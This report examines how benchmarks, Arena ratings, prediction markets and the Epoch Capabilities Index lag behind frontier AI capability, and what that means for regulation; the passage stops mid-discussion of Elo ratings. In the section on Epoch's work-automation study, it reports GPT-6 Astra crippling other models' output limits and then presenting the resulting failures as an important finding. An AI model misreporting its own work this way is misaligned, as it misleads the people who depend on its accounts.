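# Benchmarks, arena ratings and market signals as measures of frontier AI capability: delay, manipulation and use in regulation

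## What does it mean for a measure of AI capability to lag?

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. A model's capability is what it can do when properly set up and prompted. Nobody can determine this from the model's code or size, so companies, investors and governments rely on indirect signals: scores on fixed tests, ratings that websites compute from users' votes, prices in betting and financial markets, and forecasts. These signals usually show a capability some time after it first exists, and this delay is called lag. The lag can be days or many months, and if a developer never releases a model, the signals may never show its capability.

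### Tests, votes and bets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Because the questions stay the same, this year's scores are comparable with last year's, but there are no new scores until somebody runs the test again. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

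A rating is a score that a site computes from contests between models. The best-known site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A user types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes a branch of Arena in which users request a website or web application. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor one fixed strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference in strength between two competitors.

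A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 60 cents, the price can be read as a probability of about 60%. One contract on the exchange Polymarket, as reproduced by the data site Struct, pays out according to which company owns the top-ranked model on Arena's text leaderboard at noon US Eastern time on December 31, 2026. The leaderboard is the contract's settlement source, the page used to determine who gets paid. Share prices and expert forecasts are loosely similar because they also reflect people's expectations, though share prices aren't settled against a leaderboard.

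Laws and company policies set thresholds on these measures, which are levels at which a legal duty or a company's own commitment begins to apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview refers to one such threshold, AI that speeds up research enough for two years of progress to happen in one.

### From the end of training to an official decision

Mythos Preview also shows how public measures can lag behind the models a company uses internally. Anthropic let its staff use an early version widely from February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. On April 7 the company published its test results and opened the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, but did not offer it to the general public. For those six weeks, Anthropic's staff were using the most capable model it had trained, and no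 public leaderboard listed it.

The *access delay* is the time from the moment a capability exists until the people who produce a signal can use the model. The starting point is somewhat unclear because developers save many versions during training and may already use an early one, so it is convenient to count from the end of training. The delay varies widely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Of the 20 researchers in that study who clearly answered a question about the deployment of models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and only a fifth expected public deployment.

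Recent events fit that expectation. Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September 2026, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models at all. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a partial remedy, that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

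Access also depends on where people live. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that 11% of model releases came to the European Union later than to the United States, or not at all. For the United Kingdom, the figure was 7%.

The *measurement delay* is the time testers need, once they have the model, to test it and publish their results. It shrinks when a developer gives them early access. The evaluation group METR prepared its report on GPT-5 in partnership with OpenAI and dated it August 7, 2025, the day the model was released. Its report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, prepared without DeepSeek's involvement, is dated March 5, 2025, about six weeks after release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists both dates.

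Early access can still be too short to be very useful. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the testing windows that companies and evaluators have disclosed, though an AI model did most of the searching. The windows range from three working days for the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 to about four weeks for METR's access to GPT-5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments would have taken too long.

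Publishing the results of an evaluation can add weeks of delay. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models between February 16 and March 16. The report appeared on May 19, 64 days after that access ended. Even so, METR (2026) argues in a progress report that periodic checks of a whole company are a more promising way to assess risks from misaligned models than tests of one model on its release. Periodic checks can follow a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a launch.

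A signal may adjust only gradually to new results, because many signals are averages in which new data must outweigh old. If a chatbot has won 500 of 1,000 contests and its developer then swaps in a better model under the same name, one that wins 70% of the time, the overall win rate after another 1,000 contests is 60%, halfway between the old rate and the new one. Reaching 68%, nine-tenths of the way, takes 9,000 new contests. The time this takes is the *estimation delay*. A model that enters under a new name has no old record to outweigh, but the site must still collect enough votes to place it with any confidence. *Minimizing Age of Information with Soft Updates* (2018) distinguishes hard updates, which remove the staleness of data all at once, from soft updates, which start to reduce it immediately but work gradually. A first benchmark score is close to a hard update, while a pooled rating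 is close to a soft one.

The *decision delay* is the time an authority or company then takes to notice the signal, check it and decide. Outsiders often cannot tell how long that is. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the White House had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, although large companies had read it. Reviews of decisions can also lag. On May 8, METR (2026) posted a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By then, Anthropic's staff had been working for ten weeks with Mythos Preview, which the company calls significantly more capable.

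The last delay is the *action delay*, the time from the decision to its effect. A developer needs time to build safeguards or to restrict a model that customers already use. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model run, no order can recall the copies people have downloaded. Economists make a similar distinction in monetary and fiscal policy. The inside lag is the time a government takes to recognise a shock and respond, and the outside lag is the time the response takes to affect the economy.

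### Late, saturated, noisy or beside the point

People often call a signal late when it has a different fault. One way to tell the faults apart is to imagine that every developer stopped improving its models for a year. A signal that was only late would catch up with the models' actual capability. A noisy one would become more stable if testers kept repeating the measurement. A saturated benchmark would stay uninformative, and a measure of the wrong thing would stay wrong however much data testers collected.

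A test is saturated when top models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, apply the term only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approach the highest level that the data suggest is attainable. By their measure, 29 of 60 text benchmarks showed saturation. When top scores cluster well below any ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, because scores may still diverge with a better generation of models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that scores on an ageing test can be correct yet become less informative each year, as more questions become easy for every strong model. On a chart, this looks the same as delay or a pause in progress, but waiting does not help because the test has no harder questions on which a newer model could show what it can do.

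Noise is chance variation. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points, so a rival's three-point lead could easily be due to chance. More questions or votes reduce the noise, but collecting votes takes time, so a site that waits for a more precise rating has a longer estimation delay.

Some measures track something other than capability. Votes on Arena record which answer people prefer, so a model that produces an attractive page can beat a more capable model that produces a plainer one. Benchmarks can also mislead. An OECD article describes an "evaluation gap" and, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, explains that tests often fail to predict real-world performance because results are inflated or test conditions differ from real ones.

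### Why a price can change every minute and still be late

A signal can update often and still carry old information. *Update or Wait* (2016), a paper on communication networks, measures this with the "age of information". If the newest information received by time *t* was generated at time *u*, its age is *t* − *u*. Sending more messages does not necessarily lower the age. In one of the paper's examples, a second update arrives almost instantly but adds nothing new because the source took both samples at the same moment.

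If a website redraws a leaderboard every minute but no new votes have entered the calculation for ten days, the update interval is one minute and the information is ten days old. Any figure computed only from that leaderboard relies on the same ten-day-old information.

A market price may well move before the rating does, because traders also read rumours, watch for launch announcements and try models for themselves. But the price is still a forecast of the rating. A trader might learn in February that a company has finished by far the best model in the world but will not release it before June. That gives the trader no reason to buy the company's side of a contract that settles on a public leaderboard at the end of March. The price can therefore be an excellent forecast of the leaderboard without reflecting the new model's existence.

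### How the delays add up

In this invented timeline, a developer finishes a model called Heron on February 1, 2027. A law imposes duties on developers once a public capability index, built from several benchmarks, shows one of their models above a threshold. Heron's capability is above that threshold from its first day.

| Date (2027) | Event | Delay that ends here | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Training ends and staff begin to use Heron | | |
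| March 22 | A few partner companies get restricted access | | |
| May 3 | Public release; independent testers get access | Access | 91 |
| May 24 | Testers publish the first benchmark scores | Measurement | 21 |
| June 14 | Enough scores are in for the index to pass the threshold | Estimation | 21 |
| July 26 | The regulator confirms the result and issues a decision | Decision | 42 |
| September 20 | The developer's new safeguards are in place | Action | 56 |

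The index passes the threshold 133 days after Heron reaches that level, and the safeguards arrive after 231 days. A prediction market on whether the index would pass the threshold by May 31 would have followed its rules in paying the traders who bet against it, even though Heron had reached that level almost four months earlier.

Meanwhile, frontier models keep improving. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 ECI points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that the frontier gains very roughly two points a month, or about 9 points before Heron appears in the index and about 15 before the safeguards are working. By then, the developer may be using a model that is ahead of the one the regulator examined by nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

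The delays can be added together because each stage starts only after the previous one ends. If the developer had given the testers access on March 22, they could have published on May 3, and the total delay would have been three weeks shorter. Updating the index more often would have saved almost no time, since most of the delay came from access and the official response.

### Why a regulator should care more than a customer

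The access delay hardly matters to a customer, who can only choose among products already on sale. If a ranking is three weeks late, the customer uses a slightly worse product for three weeks and then switches. The customer can also try two products side by side instead of relying on the ranking. A delay that affects all products equally may not even change their order in the ranking.

A regulator has to know whether a capability has reached a certain level anywhere, so it has to measure lag from a point before public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a company's internal use of its models as coming before public release, since the strongest internal systems help to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models may only ever be used inside the company. The public learns what a released model can do at launch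 or soon after, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether internal models go through the same assessment. A regulator without a right of access cannot try these models itself, as a customer can with a released product.

Acting too late and acting too early also have different consequences. A dangerous capability may do irreversible harm, while a premature rule can burden developers for no benefit. Policymakers face a version of this problem that the OECD article calls the "AI evidence dilemma", in which they must either act early on thin evidence or accept the risk while they wait for better evidence. Delay makes the dilemma worse, because even complete evidence describes an earlier model. A regulator who wants safeguards in place when models reach a given level of capability may therefore have to set the threshold below that level, by as much as capability is likely to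 grow before the signal arrives and the response takes effect.

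## How long does a benchmark score stay informative?

A threshold tied to a benchmark works only while a stronger model can still score noticeably higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this period lasts one to two years for most recent tests. It was already short before ChatGPT. *The Benchmark Ceiling* reports that models passed human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within 18 months of its introduction.

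### From launch to replacement

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* presents Humanity's Last Exam as a harder replacement for saturated tests such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which models were scoring above 90%. According to Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Most tests of this kind start with low scores because their makers want room above the best current model. In January 2025, the paper *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan and colleagues, reported 8% for the best model on the full set.

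Twenty-two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the rise may come from the tools Fable 5.2 could use. The test's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). Refining a test can make each point more trustworthy, but if a leading model starts at 68%, the test has much less room to show improvement than if it starts at 8%.

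SWE-bench Verified was a headline measure of coding ability for 18 months. Its 500 problems come from real issues in open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code, writes a change, and passes if hidden tests confirm that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the benchmark to the company's safety policy, in which the ability to complete software tasks without human help was a key part of one risk level.

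In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty problems and to contamination, the presence of test material in training data. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so engineers examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another, the description covered only one of the three issues whose fixes were tested.

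These figures imply a ceiling of about 84%, the score of a model that solved every problem except the roughly 82 faulty ones (16% of the set). The leader, at 80.9%, had perhaps three points left to gain, so the slow rise in scores is weak evidence that progress in coding slowed. The true ceiling is less certain, because a model that has memorized a solution can pass a faulty problem, and the engineers did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably.

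Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark of that name "Flawed", and the problem is fairly common. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced verdicts on four more benchmarks and rated three of them "Flawed". Scores on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the successor, also rose quickly. By June, four months after the recommendation, Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reported 80.3% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 58.6%, so the test still separated leading models then.

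### How many tests have stopped ranking the leaders?

Akhtar and colleagues, who found saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks, used an index that compares the spread of top scores with their likely error. They take the difference between the best score and the fifth-best, divide it by its standard error to get *R*, and compute

saturation index = exp(−*R*²).

The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are too close together for the test to rank them, and close to 0 when the gap between their scores is large compared with the error. The paper counts a value of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 14 of the 29 saturated benchmarks were in the very high group.

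The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the paper calculates errors. Because some benchmarks are enormous, it treats a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the five leading models score between 78% and 81% on a test of 500 questions. With about 22 effective questions, the index is 0.94, which is very high. With all 500, it is 0.25, which the paper classes as low. When the researchers switched between these rules on real data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The paper is therefore more reliable on which kinds of test saturate sooner than on exactly how many have saturated.

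Older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. *EvalSafetyGap* gives saturation rates of 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, so much of the saturation apparently happens in the first two years. Akhtar and colleagues' sampling method may hide part of the effect of age, because a benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, which would exclude tests that developers had abandoned early. Expert-written tests held up better than others. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but the evidence for this is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

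A score can also go out of date on a test that is far from saturated. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a test of knowledge about Taiwan whose makers chose questions so that models available in August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By October 14, only 29 of the 108 models on its leaderboard were in that band, and the best had 91.6%. The paper distinguishes how long a test separates models, which is a long time, from how long a stated score range stays true, which was about six weeks. Scores on the leaderboard, which includes weak models, still span 91 points. A customer choosing a cheap model might find the test useful for years after it has stopped ranking the best ones.

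### Why a test measures well only near its own difficulty

A simple model explains why tests lose their value at both ends. Give each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale, and let a slope *α* determine how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The expected score is then

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

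The table below uses an invented test of 500 questions with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. The last column estimates how precisely the test could locate each model on the capability scale if chance were the only source of error.

| Model's capability | Expected score | Score after gaining 5 points of capability | Standard error, in capability points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (far below) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.7 |
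| 150 (at the test's difficulty) | 50.0% | 73.1% | 0.4 |
| 175 (far above) | 99.3% | 99.8% | 2.7 |

The same improvement raises a score by 23 points in the middle of the curve and by about half a point at the top. Scores at the top are even less informative than the table suggests, because real tests contain mistakes. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, that error is several times larger than the difference between the last model's two scores. At the bottom, a few lucky guesses have a similar effect.

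No single test covers a long period of progress. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined 39 models' scores on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025 and found that scores on these benchmarks passed 90% at different times. To compare models several years apart, researchers have to connect an old set of tests to a new one.

### Joining tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the logistic formula above. Epoch AI uses the known scores to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI says the index draws on 41 benchmarks.

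Models that took more than one test link those tests together. Suppose tests X and Y both have a slope of 0.2. An old model took only X and scored 50%, so its capability equals X's difficulty. A second model took both tests and scored 90% on X and 20% on Y. By the formula, it is 11 points above X's difficulty and 7 points below Y's, so Y is about 18 points harder than X. A new model that took only Y and scored 60% is 2 points above Y's difficulty. It is therefore about 20 points more capable than the old model, although the two never took the same test.

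One shared model is too few to link two benchmarks reliably, so the method needs many. Ho and colleagues fitted the original version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Links to the newest tests are the least reliable, because few models have scored well on them. The researchers warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of such tests, and they ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the hardest. Within about a year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on it.

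The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so different sets of numbers can predict the same benchmark scores. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A capability score is meaningful only relative to these two values, so a score of 160 places a model above GPT-5 by half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

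Real benchmarks differ widely in slope. Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model rated 140 on the same scale should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one rated 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models near its difficulty, but it stops being informative sooner as models improve.

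Epoch AI now estimates all these quantities with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each. It publishes the average of that range as the model's ECI, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The two anchor models have fixed values and therefore no interval, and every other interval shows uncertainty relative to them. Epoch AI also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier ones count for less.

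A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts tests on a common scale. The rule is sensible because scores outside this range give little information about capability, but it can delay the index when progress is fast. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. None of these would count toward the four the model needs. An exceptionally strong model might not enter the index until someone tested it on harder benchmarks, which might first have to be built.

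Epoch AI estimates models' ECI values and benchmark difficulties jointly, so a model's ECI may change even if nobody has tested it again. A new score can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which affects every model that took it. Claude Fable 5.1 had an ECI of 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23. A law with a threshold of 165 would have had to specify which value counted.

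A model can get different results on the same benchmark, depending on its settings and the software around it, so the rule for choosing among those results also matters. Using the best result comes closer to measuring the model's capability, but it favours models with more test runs. If five runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best will on average be about 3.5 points above the model's true score. Switching from typical to best results would therefore raise some models' scores more than others, even if the models had not changed.

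### The speed of the frontier

The ECI scale sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. On October 23, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place, just ahead of two models at 166. The public frontier is therefore growing by about 14 ECI points a year, or a little over one point a month. This estimate rests on only two endpoints, and revising the latest value by two points would change it by more than a tenth.

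The earlier rough estimate of two points a month now looks too high. At 14 points a year, the developer of the invented model Heron would have advanced about 5 points by the time Heron appeared in the index, and about 9 by the time its safeguards were working, instead of the 9 and 15 estimated earlier.

How long a benchmark stays useful depends on its slope, meaning how fast scores rise with capability, and on how fast frontier models improve. Going from an expected score of 20% to one of 80% takes 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At the present speed, frontier models would cross that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. If progress were twice as fast, both periods would halve. A regulator who wants a test to last may therefore prefer one with a gentle slope, even though it needs more questions to measure a given difference precisely.

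In its original units, the index rose by 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly 13 to 16 of today's points a year, judging by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in the original units, so the public frontier has not obviously accelerated since. Progress may have accelerated inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress on the company's internal index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

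### How long would a sudden acceleration take to show?

Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They simulated models whose capability grew steadily until a chosen date and then faster, while new benchmarks became harder at a constant rate, and generated noisy scores from these. Their method estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone. It then fitted a line with one bend to the strongest models' estimated capabilities over time, placing the bend where it best matched the data. If the line was steeper after the bend by more than a set ratio, the method reported an acceleration.

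With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. It detected accelerations of four or eight times only slightly sooner. Noise affected detection time far more. Raising it from half to four times the assumed level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster if all models accelerated than if only a quarter did. The case where only a quarter accelerate may be closer to what would happen if one company automated its research before its rivals.

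The method also raised many false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time (14% to 54%, depending on the conditions). If one period in ten really contained an acceleration and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be genuine. The paper recommends it only as a prompt for further investigation, which seems right, because a government that imposed a costly rule after every alarm would usually be responding to a false one.

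When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores, it placed a bend in April 2024, where growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the factor of two they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. The bend came several months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the data ran well into 2025, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have detected the bend by the summer of 2024. The figure of two to three months also excludes the access delay.

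### METR's time horizon

An ECI score is hard to interpret because its unit is arbitrary. METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. Its researchers collect software tasks, measure how long skilled people need for them, and have each AI model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. This length is measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may spend more or less than two hours on such a task.

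*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts the time horizon at two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, about two hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The seven-month doubling time in its title describes the longer trend. Since 2024, horizons have grown faster, at about tenfold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The ECI implies a similar rate. When Epoch AI launched it, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

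The estimates become less certain as models approach the longest tasks in the set. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Success on many short tasks sets a lower limit on the horizon, but the upper limit depends on failures on long tasks, and the original set had just 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

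If a model solves 10 of those 14, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 88%. At 45%, the horizon is a little below the length of these tasks, but at 88% it could be several times longer. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of long tasks to 31 and the total from 170 to 228, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. If a model solved 22 of the 31 long tasks, almost the same proportion, the plausible range would be 53% to 84%.

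By March the larger task set was also becoming saturated. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting a setting that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme values lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. When a model fails few tasks, the data constrain the curve less, so the estimate depends more on the curve's assumed shape.

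*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the effect of errors in METR's human task times, which come from a limited number of people and are sometimes guesses. If the measured times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time still changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. A possible exception is that METR may have given the hardest tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

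In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor always makes it harder for a model by the same amount. In data from 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Above that, it rose in line with the logarithm of human time. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth in horizons may have required little improvement in the models, which matters to anyone who uses the whole historical curve to predict the next few years.

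*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities in AI research as also "getting harder to measure". In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the tasks that depend on judgment. One of these was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

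Results on test tasks may exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at an 80% success rate with figures published by OpenAI and Google for their internal research tasks. The horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. However, Naam inferred the horizons from the models' ECI scores, so the comparison depends on an old relationship between the ECI and METR's measure still holding for much stronger models. The tasks also differ, since companies' internal work is messier and some of it may be impossible. These problems probably don't explain all of a 33-fold gap, but the gap can't be used as a measured correction to METR's results.

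### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has also compared benchmark scores with its own staff's work. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each.

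A model could meet most of the requirements and still produce something unusable. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the study if an employee had submitted it. They had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Tests based on real work can saturate too, and their scores are harder to compare over time if researchers keep removing the easy tasks.

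In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that no model met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level at the top of the ECI. If scores under Epoch AI's marking scheme followed a logistic curve with a slope between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a 17-point gap at this level would correspond to 4 to 11 ECI points. At the frontier's current pace, that is about four to ten months of progress that the ECI did not show.

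The study is small and covers the work of one research organisation. Another test of professional work produced the opposite ranking in the same month. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they judged it bad at software engineering. Both results can be right if the models are good at different things, which would also explain why the models tie on an index that summarises each with a single number.

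Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software support this explanation. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index (ECI) and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. Two earlier models differed more on the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges decide whether a client would accept an AI's work on real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported acceptable work on 15.8% of projects for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, which was about three points behind on the ECI. An ECI threshold would treat such models as almost the same, so a rule about one activity, such as automated software development, also needs a test of that activity.

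## How fast does an arena rating respond to a new or changed model?

Arena collects votes all day, but how soon its ratings show a sudden jump in what models can do depends mostly on how it turns those votes into ratings. Arena has used two methods. The one it adopted in December 2023 gives much steadier ratings, but it adjusts very slowly when a model changes under the same name.

### From votes to a rating

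Arena picks two models at random for each contest and hides their names until the user has voted for a winner or a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that sets out the method, presents it as a way to collect fresh requests from ordinary users. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site drops votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns and from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity. It also limits how often the same popular prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes.

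Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, launched the site that May with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Under Elo, a model rated *R*_A should beat one rated *R*_B with probability

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, a 100-point lead gives 64% and a 400-point lead gives 91%. After each vote, the model's rating moves by

change = *K* × (result − *E*),

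where the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The constant *K* sets the size of the step. With *K* = 4, the value Arena used at first, a model gains 2 points for beating an equal and 3.6 for beating one rated 400 points higher. This is "online" Elo because the rating changes after every contest and the calculation never returns to earlier ones.

### Speed against noise

Suppose a model suddenly improves and keeps meeting opponents of about its own strength whose ratings are fixed and correct. In a near-even match, each point of error in the model's rating shifts its expected result by about 0.00144. On average, each vote therefore removes a fraction *K* × 0.00144 of the remaining error. With *K* = 4, that is 0.58% per vote, so half the error is gone after about 120 votes. With *K* = 32, a common value in chess, halving the error takes about 15 votes.

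A larger *K* makes an Elo rating respond faster but also makes it noisier. Each result moves the rating up or down by about *K*/2 points through luck alone, however long the model has been on the site. The rating therefore varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about 9.3 × √*K* points, which is 19 points for *K* = 4 and 53 for *K* = 32. Only 26 points separated the first and tenth models on the Text Arena, the board for everyday chat, when Arena (2026) updated it on November 22, so even Elo with *K* = 4 would have kept reordering them by chance.

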